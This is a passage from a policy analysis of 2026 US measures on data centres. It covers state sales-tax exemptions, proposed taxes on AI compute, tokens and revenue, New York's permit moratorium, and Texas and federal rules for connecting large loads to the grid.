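A rise of 4% to 6% is therefore more realistic for a new site. The rise would be closer to the full tax rate where repeal also made building materials taxable, as it would in Pennsylvania. State rates in Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington range from just under 6% to 6.5%, although local sales taxes can push the total above 7%. Tax as a share of spending also rises over a site's life, because the owner replaces the chips but not the building. With three sets of hardware, a 6% tax on the 100 MW site would come to $360 million on $7 billion of spending, or 5.1%.

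### When power is scarcer than money

Whether an increase of that size changes where a company builds depends on what else is delaying the project. The hardware at the 100 MW site loses about $400 million in value each year, or about $33 million for each month it sits idle. Texas's $125 million tax therefore equals the value lost in just under four months of delay. A company with chips ready to install would lose less by paying the tax in a state that could supply power now than by waiting a year for power in a state with an exemption.

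Taxes matter more when two sites can offer power equally soon. Ohio and Pennsylvania share a border and a regional grid operator. Since Ohio's freeze, a developer with comparable sites in both states would save nearly $120 million on the first 100 MW of hardware by choosing Pennsylvania. If exemptions decide locations anywhere, they should do so there, so a shift in new applications from Ohio to Pennsylvania would be stronger evidence of their effect than any company's statement. A shift could still have other causes, though Pennsylvania's new building standards would push developers toward Ohio.

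Scarcity also affects who bears the cost of a tax. If developers are competing for the few sites with power, a tax lowers what they will pay for land, so landowners bear some of the cost and the same data centres are still built. Where land and power are plentiful, landowners have less room to cut their prices, and developers are more likely to cancel or go elsewhere.

### Moving within the country and leaving it

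When a state loses a project, its finances suffer equally whether the project goes to another state, goes abroad or is cancelled, but national computing capacity is affected only in the last two cases. TechRadar expects new projects to go to the states that keep their exemptions. If so, repeal elsewhere would redistribute data centres within the United States without reducing their number, though moving might delay a project by some months and could put more strain on the second state's grid.

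Manuel Guzman, one of the five Pennsylvania representatives who voted against repeal, mentioned a data centre proposed for the district and said that the country was in a "cold war" over AI, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). The proposed data centre is a good reason for a local representative to keep the exemption. But Guzman overlooked the difference between losing a data centre to another state and losing it to another country. A data centre that moved from Pennsylvania to Kentucky would not help a foreign rival.

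The distinction is less reassuring as more states withdraw their exemptions, because companies have fewer places to go. If every state charged 6% and companies kept their equipment budgets fixed, they would buy 5.7% less equipment. The record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months, so a 5.7% reduction is less than one month's growth at that pace. Companies might also spend more to make up the difference, or a chip shortage might limit them before the tax did. In a shortage, chips that one buyer gives up go to another, so total capacity depends on how many chips factories can produce, and the tax mainly affects who gets them.

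Some of those buyers would be abroad, and a tax in every state would make foreign sites relatively cheaper. But a company that left to avoid a cost increase of 4% to 6% would still need to find a country with enough power, a quick grid connection and permission to import the chips. In the near term, states are more likely to attach conditions to the exemptions they keep. Louisiana, where Meta is building a site that could grow to 5 GW, now requires data centres to supply all of their own additional power to qualify, 李 reports. Miller expects more states to follow Louisiana than to repeal their exemptions. Generating that power could cost a developer more than the sales tax.

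## Proposals to tax computing power or AI output

State sales taxes and Virginia's electricity tax treat a bank's servers and an AI company's servers alike. In 2025 and 2026, politicians and technology executives proposed taxes aimed more directly at AI: on its chips, its computing time, the text its models process or the money it earns. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), written for a research group at Vanderbilt University, lists the options. One argument for taxing AI is that AI companies pay little tax now. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so owe no federal corporate income tax. Another is that AI may reduce the amount of paid work, and taxes on work supply about three quarters of federal revenue.

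### Who has proposed what

Several proposals would tax tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, argued in an op-ed that a token tax is practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers.

In August 2026 Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, it would charge large AI companies either 2% of the market value of the tokens their models process or 3% of what customers pay the companies, whichever is more. Both rates would rise if unemployment passed 5%, and the money would create jobs in fields such as housing and child care. The 3% charge is larger when a company sells all its tokens at the market price, but the 2% charge applies if it gives away more than a third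 of its output by value, because free tokens have a market value but bring in no sales.

Models that anyone can download are harder to tax because there may be no seller. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) explains that in that case the company running the model would pay, but only if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to establish why a company had let people go.

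In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a 3% tax on revenue from model use. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token charges in April 2026, with the proceeds reserved for displaced workers, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The investor Mark Cuban prefers a flat charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, with exemptions for open-source models and models running on people's own devices, Digital Today reports. The AI Daily Brief says a plan from Mallory McMorrow, then a Senate candidate in Michigan, would cost a fraction of a cent per token. Even a hundredth of a cent per token would be $100 per million tokens, 200 times Cuban's upper limit.

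Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September 2026 that would tax digital advertising revenue, AI companies' excess profits, and AI use as measured by the data it generates. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the revenue would fund job programmes and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of half the shares of any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, and pay dividends to the public. Neither bill had a co-sponsor in late September. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has drafted an excise on AI companies' revenue with rates that rise with size, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026).

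Other federal proposals would tax data centres. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a tax on data centres' gross receipts at "a low single-digit rate". Senator Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, whose staff wrote the proposal, would give priority to people whom AI harms economically. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon wants to tax sites above 1 MW at 1 cent per kWh, close to Virginia's 1.1 cents. She expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year for uses such as affordable housing and public lands, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

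Chips already face a limited federal tax. According to Miller (2026) in *Understanding the New Tariffs on Advanced Computing Chips*, the United States has charged a 25% tariff on some imported advanced chips since January 2026 and also takes a share of the revenue from some chip exports.

### What harm a compute tax would price

A standard economic reason to tax an activity, besides raising money, is that it harms others. A corrective tax is a charge equal to that harm. If each tonne of a factory's output does $5 of damage to its neighbours, a tax of $5 per tonne makes the factory count that damage as a cost. The factory then produces only the tonnes that are worth more than their full cost, including the damage. The tax works well only if its base rises and falls with the harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes tax bases that closely track a harm from those that measure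 AI activity in general, and compute is mostly in the second group.

A charge on peak electricity demand would match the costs that data centres impose on the grid much better than a charge on calculations. A chip running on a mild night, when power stations have spare capacity, costs other customers almost nothing, but the same chip running through a summer peak may force a utility to build new lines. Utility commissions can already impose a charge on peak demand.

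The cost to society of lost jobs is harder to estimate. When AI replaces a worker, the employer and its customers gain some of what the worker loses, so the full wage isn't a net loss to society. But the government loses tax revenue and pays benefits, and a town can suffer badly if many people lose work at once. Compute is a weak measure of this damage because the same hour of computing could help to design a drug or replace a call centre. Tokens are a better measure because they track use, but a tax on tokens would be the same whether they help a nurse or replace a clerk.

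Weinberg's 10% tax on tokens is meant to roughly match the payroll tax rate employers pay, but it would raise much less money if the tokens cost much less than the salary they replace. An employer pays $4,590 in payroll tax on a $60,000 salary. If $6,000 worth of tokens can do the same work, a 10% tax on them would raise $600.

Catastrophic risk is a better reason to tax training compute in particular, because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models. The tax would equal the added probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the tax should be $10 million for a training run that adds a one-in-a-million chance of it, and $10 billion for one that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance. Nobody can say which figure is closer for a real model. Two runs of the same size can also carry very different risks, and a compute tax would apply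 even to the computing companies use for safety tests. When harm may rise steeply past some threshold, a limit is usually safer than a price. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that this is because a regulator who sets a price can't be sure how much of the activity companies will pay for.

The bills' sponsors mostly talk about jobs and local costs, and their rates look more like ways to raise money than estimates of harm.

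### The objection from tax theory

Most economists who oppose these taxes rely on a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. If a government can set a separate tax on everything households buy and sell, and can tax away pure profits, it should not tax what businesses buy from each other, even if it badly needs money. Taxes on consumption can raise the same amount while leaving companies free to produce in the cheapest way.

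Suppose an insurer can pay a clerk $100 to process some claims or pay $95 for an AI system to do it. A 10% tax on AI raises its price to $104.50, so the insurer chooses the clerk. The work now uses $5 more of the economy's resources, and the AI tax raises nothing. The economist Albrecht wrote *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* in reply to Simon Johnson, who had called such a tax sensible. Albrecht considers it about as bad as a tax can be by these standards. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) adds that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and do little to protect workers.

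The theorem doesn't rule out corrective taxes, because it assumes that nobody outside the market suffers uncompensated harm. It also assumes that displaced workers can find other work at the going wage. Suppose $20 of the clerk's $100 is tax, and the clerk would willingly work for $80 but would otherwise have no job. Then the economy gives up only $80 worth of the clerk's time, less than the $95 that the AI system costs, so the insurer's switch to AI is wasteful. How often this happens depends on how quickly people find new jobs, which is uncertain.

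Supporters also point out that the existing tax code is far from neutral. Ramzanali cites $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and argues that the law taxes capital more lightly than labour. This is a good argument for changing how the law taxes capital in general, but a weaker one for taxing AI alone, because other labour-saving machines would keep their tax advantage.

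The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood accept that AI may reduce revenue from wage taxes but reject taxes on compute for now. They compare such taxes to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", as quoted by djarid, a critic of their work. In an essay for the think tank Brookings, they support token taxes on consumers but would exempt sales to businesses. This follows the 1971 theorem closely but conflicts with Casar's aim, because an insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax, while a student using a chatbot would.

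In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek, who is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, and Lockwood argue that governments can rely more on taxing consumption as AI displaces workers. In a later stage, AI systems might use a growing share of the economy's resources for themselves, leaving human consumption too small a tax base. Taxing the AI systems directly could then make sense. Korinek and Lockwood's objection to compute taxes might therefore not hold in the later stage, and a government would have to recognise when that stage had begun.

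### Comparing the tax bases

| Tax base | Can officials measure it? | Can companies avoid it by moving abroad? | Does it hit training or use? | Does it penalise efficient models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, by meter | Yes | Both | No, it rewards them |
| Chips | Yes, at purchase | Yes | Both | No, it rewards them |
| Computing time | Partly, because chips differ in speed | Yes | Either or both | No, it rewards them |
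| Tokens, at a flat charge | Partly, because models split text differently | Less easily, if the tax follows the customer | Use | Yes, if they are cheap |
| AI revenue | Partly, because companies bundle AI with other products | Less easily, if the tax follows the customer | Use | No |

Kelly's bill shows how hard it can be to measure computing. It would tax "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data, as Leahey (2026) pointed out. The tax would therefore depend more on the size of a file than on the computing used to produce it. One unit is roughly 1,700 words of plain text, so a short mathematical proof that took hours of computing could fit in one unit, while a ten-megabyte video clip would count as 1,000.

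A different weakness of flat token charges is that they are proportionally higher for cheaper models. At Cuban's upper limit of 50 cents per million tokens, the charge would equal 2% of the price of a model that sells for $25 per million, and 100% of the price of one that sells for 50 cents. Cheap models often need the least computing, so the charge would fall hardest on efficient models. It would also become a larger share of the price every year as prices fell. A tax set as a percentage of the price, as in Casar's and Weinberg's plans, avoids both problems.

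Revenue taxes are simpler, but they ignore costs. A 3% tax would take the entire profit of a company that makes $3 on $100 of sales. Michel (2026) makes this kind of objection to Wyden's plan in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*. A revenue tax can also miss a company that trains models in its own building, because no money changes hands. To address this, Wyden's staff would assign the largest operators minimum receipts, calculated from their equipment, rent, wage and electricity costs plus a profit margin. They would tax data centres in space but have not decided how to treat foreign sites that serve American customers.

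A tax based on the customer's location would in principle cover foreign sellers, who would owe the same rate on American sales. But a business could download a foreign model and run it on its own machines, and under Cuban's plan it would owe nothing.

### The same revenue from electricity and from tokens

Salinas's forecast of $1.76 billion implies that data centres would pay the tax on 176 billion kWh a year, somewhat less than the 192 billion kWh that data centres used in 2024, as estimated by Smith and colleagues. A tax of 3% on the price of tokens would raise the same amount from $58.7 billion of AI sales. The table applies both taxes to 100 MW sites that run at 70% of capacity on average. The $1 billion sales figure is illustrative.

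| What the site does | Electricity tax, 1 cent per kWh | Token tax, 3% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Stores bank records in the United States | $6.1 million | nothing |
| Trains a new AI model in the United States | $6.1 million | nothing |
| Sells $1 billion of AI output from the United States | $6.1 million | $30 million |
| Sells $1 billion of AI output to Americans from abroad | nothing | $30 million |

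The electricity tax spreads the cost across everyone who uses data centres, including bank customers who never use AI. The token tax applies only to AI sales, so the site that sells AI output pays almost five times as much as it would under the electricity tax. If sellers passed on the full tax, the token tax would add 60 cents to a $20 monthly subscription, while the electricity tax would add about 0.6% to the price of that site's output. The token tax better suits a government worried about lost jobs. The electricity tax also covers AI training, which the token tax does not, but its rate is too low to affect many decisions.

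Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that raising revenue and slowing AI are conflicting aims, because a tax that sharply cut AI use would leave little to tax. A rough calculation shows how high the rate would have to be to slow AI. If companies kept their computing budgets fixed, a tax at rate *t* on all their computing would cut what they could buy to 1 ÷ (1 + *t*) of the original amount. With growth that doubles capacity every ten months, the recent pace for power at the largest site, the delay would be

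delay in months = 10 × log₂(1 + *t*)

A 3% tax would set companies back by about 13 days and a 10% tax by six weeks. A 100% tax would set them back by ten months, but it would also give them a strong reason to build abroad.

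## New York's pause on permits for large data centres

A tax would have to be very high to delay AI development by a year, but a state can delay a building just by withholding a permit. New York became the first state to withhold permits for large data centres statewide on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. Hochul's stated concerns were local. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes the governor as saying "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and reports that Hochul also mentioned water and noise.

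### What the order holds back

The order applies to building or expanding data centres that use, or could use, 50 MW or more, so a developer can't avoid it by promising to run a 60 MW site at 45 MW. New York calls these data centres hyperscale, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) puts the usual threshold for that word at 100 MW. A 50 MW site could run roughly 16,000 to 20,000 of the GB300 chips described earlier.

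The state's Department of Environmental Conservation must stop processing discretionary permits for these sites, including permits for air pollution, wetlands and water. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), registrations and coverage under general permits can still go ahead because they aren't discretionary. A developer whose backup generators pollute little enough to need only a registration might therefore be able to build during the pause.

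The pause exempts data centres that support manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026). "Research" could be hard to define, since a company that trains AI models could plausibly use the word for much of its work. Applications that the department had declared complete by 14 July also continue, even if construction hasn't begun. Kosek and Lee (2026) write in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the order doesn't stop the department from renewing permits for projects under construction, but they advise builders to check that the department agrees.

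The pause doesn't affect local permits, so towns can still approve or refuse site plans and zoning changes. But a project that also needs a discretionary state permit can't proceed on a town's approval alone. The department may ask any applicant to state in writing whether a project involves a data centre, which makes it harder to get a permit by describing the building as something else.

ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) opens by claiming that no large data centre can be built in the state for up to a year. This claim is too strong, given the exemptions and the complete applications. The one-year limit is also doubtful.

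### When the pause ends

The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes a generic environmental impact statement, which covers a whole class of projects rather than a single one. Hochul's office announced a pause of up to one year, but lawyers disagree about whether the order itself sets that limit. Kosek and Lee write that the department must submit the final study within 12 months. Phillips Lytle's lawyers found the limit in the governor's press release but not in the order.

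Phillips Lytle's account is more convincing, partly because Kosek and Lee themselves call the one-year figure "a target". The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because on either reading permits resume whenever the study is finished. If the department took 18 months, the pause would last 18 months.

Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* warns that such studies often run long without a deadline and that an open-ended pause deters investment. New York's experience with high-volume fracking, a method of extracting gas, supports the warning. The state began a similar study of fracking in 2008, finished it in 2015 and banned the practice.

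So far the data-centre study has moved quickly. The state's utility regulators published a draft list of topics in September and allowed 30 days for comments, then extended the deadline by two weeks. In October environmental groups rallied for a slower and broader study, according to their press release, readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026). They complained that the draft covered only whether the grid could handle data centres and left out household bills, noise, air pollution and water. If they are right, the study that ends the pause will not examine most of the harms that Hochul gave as reasons for the pause. The Department of Environmental Conservation must separately report on its water rules within 12 months, but the pause doesn't depend on that report.

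The groups have reason to want a slower study, which could be more thorough and would prolong the pause. Regulators still have to write a draft statement, take comments on it and publish a final version. They could finish by July 2027, but the schedule is tight. Davis Wright Tremaine expects a state white paper by 12 February 2027 and says that Hochul plans to propose legislation that year.

### The legislature's stricter bill

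The legislature had already passed its own moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642/A11560), sponsored by Senator Kristen Gonzalez. It passed on 4 June 2026 by 102 votes to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed further work, and she issued the order, which took effect immediately.

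| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| State approvals on hold | Discretionary environmental permits | All permits, registrations and licences from the environmental department |
| End of the pause | Completion of the state's study | One year after the act takes effect |
| Projects that may continue | Those with complete applications | Those already under construction |
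| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, research, education, medical care | Manufacturing, and research at public institutions |
| Who can end it early | The governor | The legislature, with the governor's signature |

The New York State Senate's bill, the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), pauses permits for 12 months but gives the environmental department 18 months to publish a report on data centres. Companies could therefore receive permits for up to six months before the state publishes its recommendations for new rules. Hochul's order avoids this problem by withholding permits until the study is finished.

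The permanent rules in the bill could matter more than the pause. Utilities would have to put data centres of 20 MW or more in a separate customer class with its own electricity and water rates, and charge that class the full cost of serving it. The new rates would have to be in force by June 2030.

Regulators would also have to charge large data centres for raising the market price of electricity. Suppose data centres use 10 billion kWh a year, everyone else uses 140 billion, and the extra demand raises the price by a tenth of a cent per kWh. The other customers then pay $140 million more. Recovering that sum from the data centres would cost them 1.4 cents per kWh, which is more than Virginia's tax. To set the charge, regulators would have to estimate what the price would have been without the data centres, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute that estimate.

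Other rules would apply to much smaller sites. Any new or existing data centre with a peak load of at least 5 MW would have to buy or generate a third of its electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, rising to two thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. Builders of new sites of 5 MW or more would have to use American steel and pay prevailing wages, the standard local rates for each trade. New sites of 20 MW or more would also have to pay for improvements in their host towns, including heat pumps and solar panels for residents.

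The legislature passed more than 750 bills in 2026, including this one. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) put it first among those still undecided in September. It was still undecided on 2 December, when Gonzalez spoke at a rally for it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Hochul has until the end of December to decide. New York governors often sign a bill after legislators agree to amend it, so Hochul could do something other than approve or veto the current text. If the bill became law unchanged on 31 December, the pause would last until the end of 2027, more than five months beyond the target for the order.

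### How much of the queue would have been built

The order justifies the pause mainly by the amount of power that companies have requested. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) quotes the order's figure of nearly 12 GW in the state's interconnection queue in May 2026, of which more than 8 GW entered the queue in 2025.

The queue includes data centres and other large users, such as chip factories. Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report* gives a total of 51 projects and 12,670 MW for the same month, up from six projects and 1,045 MW in 2022. In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, Gonzalez's office counted 28 large data centres requesting 9,682 MW. They average 346 MW each, so most of the requested power would probably be covered whether the limit is 20 MW or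 50 MW, and the lower limit mainly adds smaller projects.

Much of this capacity will probably never be built. A developer can request power at several sites and build at only one. The state's independent market monitor found that only about 500 MW of large loads had entered service in the past decade (NYISO Market Monitoring Unit, 2026). The AI boom makes the past decade a poor guide, but forecasts from the grid operator, the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), are also far below the queue. NYISO (2025) expected 2,567 MW of large-load demand by 2035, about 23% of the just over 11,000 MW then in the queue. Other scenarios went above 4,000 MW, or about 36%.

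If developers completed data centres at the same rate as other projects in the queue, these percentages would imply 2.3 to 3.5 GW of data centres by 2035, or roughly 250 to 390 MW a year. The capacity delayed by a one-year pause would then be less than half that of Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Some of the delayed projects would probably move to other states, making the effect on national computing capacity even smaller.

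These numbers weaken the case for urgency, but they also suggest that the pause does less harm than the size of the queue implies. In another argument for the pause, Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* warns that New Yorkers could end up paying for power infrastructure meant for data centres that never open. That risk is a good reason to demand deposits from developers but a weaker reason to withhold environmental permits, because a developer whose permit is on hold can keep its place in the queue.

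### Maine's veto and the spread of local pauses

Maine nearly became the first state to pause large data-centre projects. Its legislature passed a bill, LD 307, that would have stopped them for 18 months, according to Casper (2026), in *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) reports that Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development already under way at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. New York's rule for complete applications reduces the risk of a similar dispute because it protects advanced projects without naming any.

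By 8 June the Rockefeller Institute had described moratorium proposals in about 15 states, eight of them new since its previous survey. A bill in Georgia, for example, would bar local governments from permitting data centres of any size until December 2028. Such proposals are a small part of the legislation on data centres. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* puts the number of bills at more than 300, and Bernard counted 473 for 2026.

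Local governments have been much more willing to stop projects, as the Georgetown Climate Center's figure of more than 530 local bans and restrictions suggests. A Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July, Inside Climate News reported. In Lansing, New York, a local ban was advancing in November, and TeraWulf, which wants to build a data centre there, had sued the town over records requests, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026). Hochul's order does not prevent such bans, so a project could wait out the state's pause and still be blocked by a local ban.

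Polls help to explain why local politicians act. At least seven in ten Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, according to Embold Research polling cited by NY Renews, a coalition that supports the New York bill. The groups that rallied in October cite a September poll by Siena as evidence that New Yorkers overwhelmingly oppose AI data centres. Opposition to a nearby site is weaker evidence of support for a statewide pause, because people who don't want to live beside a data centre may be happy for another county to have one and share the tax revenue.

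### The case against pausing

Opponents most often object that New York will lose investment and jobs to other states. In a memo quoted by News From The States, Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State says the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates" would hurt the economy. "Expansive" is fair, because some of the mandates apply to existing 5 MW data centres, but this objection applies more to the permanent rules than to the pause.

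Ed Nadeau, who leads the New York State Pipe Trades Association, took almost the opposite view. He worried about construction jobs during the 12-month freeze but did not oppose anything else in the bill. His position is close to the best argument against a moratorium, that a state can regulate data centres without stopping them. Officials could keep reviewing each project, refuse the worst, and set conditions on water, noise and generators for the rest, tightening those conditions as they learned more. Workers and towns that wanted a project would not have to wait for a study of the whole industry.

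Supporters reply that a permit issued now allows a building that may operate for decades. If the state announced stricter rules but kept issuing permits, developers would have a strong reason to apply before the rules took effect. Some of those sites could be nearly finished by the time a long study ended. State Assembly member Anna Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, also argues that the state should study the cumulative effects of data centres before it permits more. Officials who review sites one at a time might approve five that each seem harmless but together overload a transmission line or draw too much water from a river. This argument is persuasive for electricity and water, but it does little to justify a statewide halt over noise, which a town can deal with at each site.

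A size limit is also a blunt way to choose which projects to stop. Under the order, a 55 MW site that runs on solar power and needs little water has to wait, while a 45 MW site with dirtier generators and heavy water use can get its permits. The limit also gives developers a reason to build at 49 MW. The order treats facilities on contiguous sites as one data centre, so a company can't avoid the pause by building two 49 MW facilities side by side, but it could build them a few kilometres apart.

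Splitting a project is burdensome because each site needs its own land, grid connection and local approval. A 100 MW project would need three sites to stay below the order's limit and six to stay below the bill's. A project of the average size in Gonzalez's count would need at least seven sites under the order and 18 under the bill. Splitting is therefore a realistic way to avoid the limit mainly for projects not far above it.

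### Projects on hold

The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives an early figure of $10 billion for the development that the order halted. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 330 MW, or roughly one average project in the queue. If the figure excludes servers and networking, it could represent about 1 GW. Either amount is a small part of the 9.7 GW that data centres have requested, which suggests that most of those projects were still far from construction.

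No company is yet known to have moved a project out of New York because of the order. In November, opponents were still campaigning against TeraWulf's plan in Lansing, a development at the STAMP industrial site in Genesee County, and a proposal at Greenidge, a power plant on Seneca Lake that its owners revived to mine Bitcoin, which suggests that the developers hadn't given up. The pause may do projects like these little harm at first, because developers can use the time to seek local approval and wait for a grid connection. The harm will grow if the study runs past July 2027, especially for any project that could otherwise have started construction.

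## Texas and federal rules on connecting large users to the grid

While New York withheld environmental permits to study data centres, Texas and the federal government have concentrated on grid connections. They mostly want to connect serious projects faster without leaving other customers to pay for them. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The federal Energy Department asked for national rules that October, and grid operators were still proposing them in November 2026.

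### From request to power

A developer begins by asking the local utility for a certain amount of power at a particular place and date. Engineers then model the grid at its busiest with the new load added and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another line or a power station fails. If so, they design upgrades and estimate the cost, and regulators' rules determine who pays. Once the equipment is ready, the utility energises the site, or switches on its supply, usually in stages as the operator installs servers.

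In some regions the study alone takes about nine months, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, and the upgrades can take years. A developer who needs one site therefore has good reason to apply for several and build wherever power comes first. The hardware at the 100 MW site described earlier loses about $33 million in value for each month it sits idle, so if a second application costs $100,000, it is worth making even for a 0.3% chance that the developer can open a month sooner.

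Five applications for one 500 MW project add 2,500 MW to the queue and slow the projects behind them. Engineers generally have to assume that earlier projects will go ahead, so they may plan upgrades for a data centre that never comes and then repeat the work when its developer withdraws.

This problem is extreme in Texas, which had an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests in August 2026, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). That is more than five times the 2024 peak demand of 86 GW on the state's main grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, 474 GW of data centres would cost about $14 trillion, or 17 times what the five largest builders planned to spend in 2026. ERCOT's forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six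 years, but *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) reports that ERCOT itself considers the forecasts wrong because of the influx of data centres.

### Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* covers new or expanded connections that would take a site's total load above 75 MW, and the state's Public Utility Commission may set a lower threshold. The developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first study and show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the land. It must also make a financial commitment towards the transmission equipment, such as posting security for each megawatt, and contribute to the utility's cost of connecting the site.

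To expose duplicate requests, the law requires developers to disclose any similar request in Texas whose success would lead them to change, delay or withdraw the current one. They don't have to disclose requests in other states, such as Ohio. Texas utilities may share the disclosed information only with the state commission and ERCOT, so grid operators elsewhere can't use it to check their own queues.

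The study fee is too small to deter many duplicate requests, as the calculation above suggests. Requiring site control is probably a better filter, since a developer then needs a legal interest in land for every request. The security could also be a strong deterrent, but the law lets a developer who withdraws recover some or all of it after paying any outstanding debts. If a developer posts $5 million for two years and could have earned 5% a year on it, the cost is only about $500,000 if the deposit is returned in full, compared with $5 million if it is lost.

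In an emergency, the law also lets ERCOT order a large site to start its backup generators or reduce its use, if those generators can meet at least half the site's demand. ERCOT can do this only after it has called on nearly all the other help it can buy, and the generators must still meet emission limits. Most large sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut their load when it has to impose blackouts. ERCOT must also set up a voluntary scheme that pays sites of 75 MW or more to reduce their use before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

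A data centre can also take power directly from an existing power station next door, which may leave less for everyone else. Under the law, ERCOT has 120 days to study such a deal, and the state commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or set conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the deal goes ahead.

### The governor's audit and the final Texas rules

The law left much of the detail to the commission. In June 2026 the commission and ERCOT agreed to study projects of 75 MW or more in batches, replacing individual reviews that officials called "lengthy and repetitive", Utility Dive reported. Studying projects together lets engineers plan one set of upgrades for the whole batch. E&E News' *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* reports that the commission reduced the non-refundable fees when it set the entry criteria for the first batch, known as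 Batch Zero.

In early August Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero. Developers who fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). These steps put new connections on hold in Texas, the state with the most large AI sites, three weeks after New York paused its permits.

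The commission adopted its final connection standards on 18 September. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee from its March draft and gave developers more time to reach the milestones for energising their sites. Developers of serious projects would have had to pay the fee as well as those of speculative ones, and large companies could have paid it most easily. But dropping it removed one of the stronger deterrents to duplicate requests.

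### The federal proceeding

On 23 October 2025 the Energy Department directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. According to White & Case, the department wanted standard study deposits, joint studies of new loads and new power stations, and a rule that the new customer pay the full cost of grid upgrades. The department also argued that FERC had authority over large loads that connect directly to the interstate transmission network. FERC had historically left those connections to the states, and state regulators objected.

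FERC answered on 18 June 2026 with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) is addressed to PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale power market across 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. FERC found that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they didn't clearly set out how PJM would study and charge for large loads. PJM had 60 days to defend its rules or propose changes, and could ask for up to 90 more.

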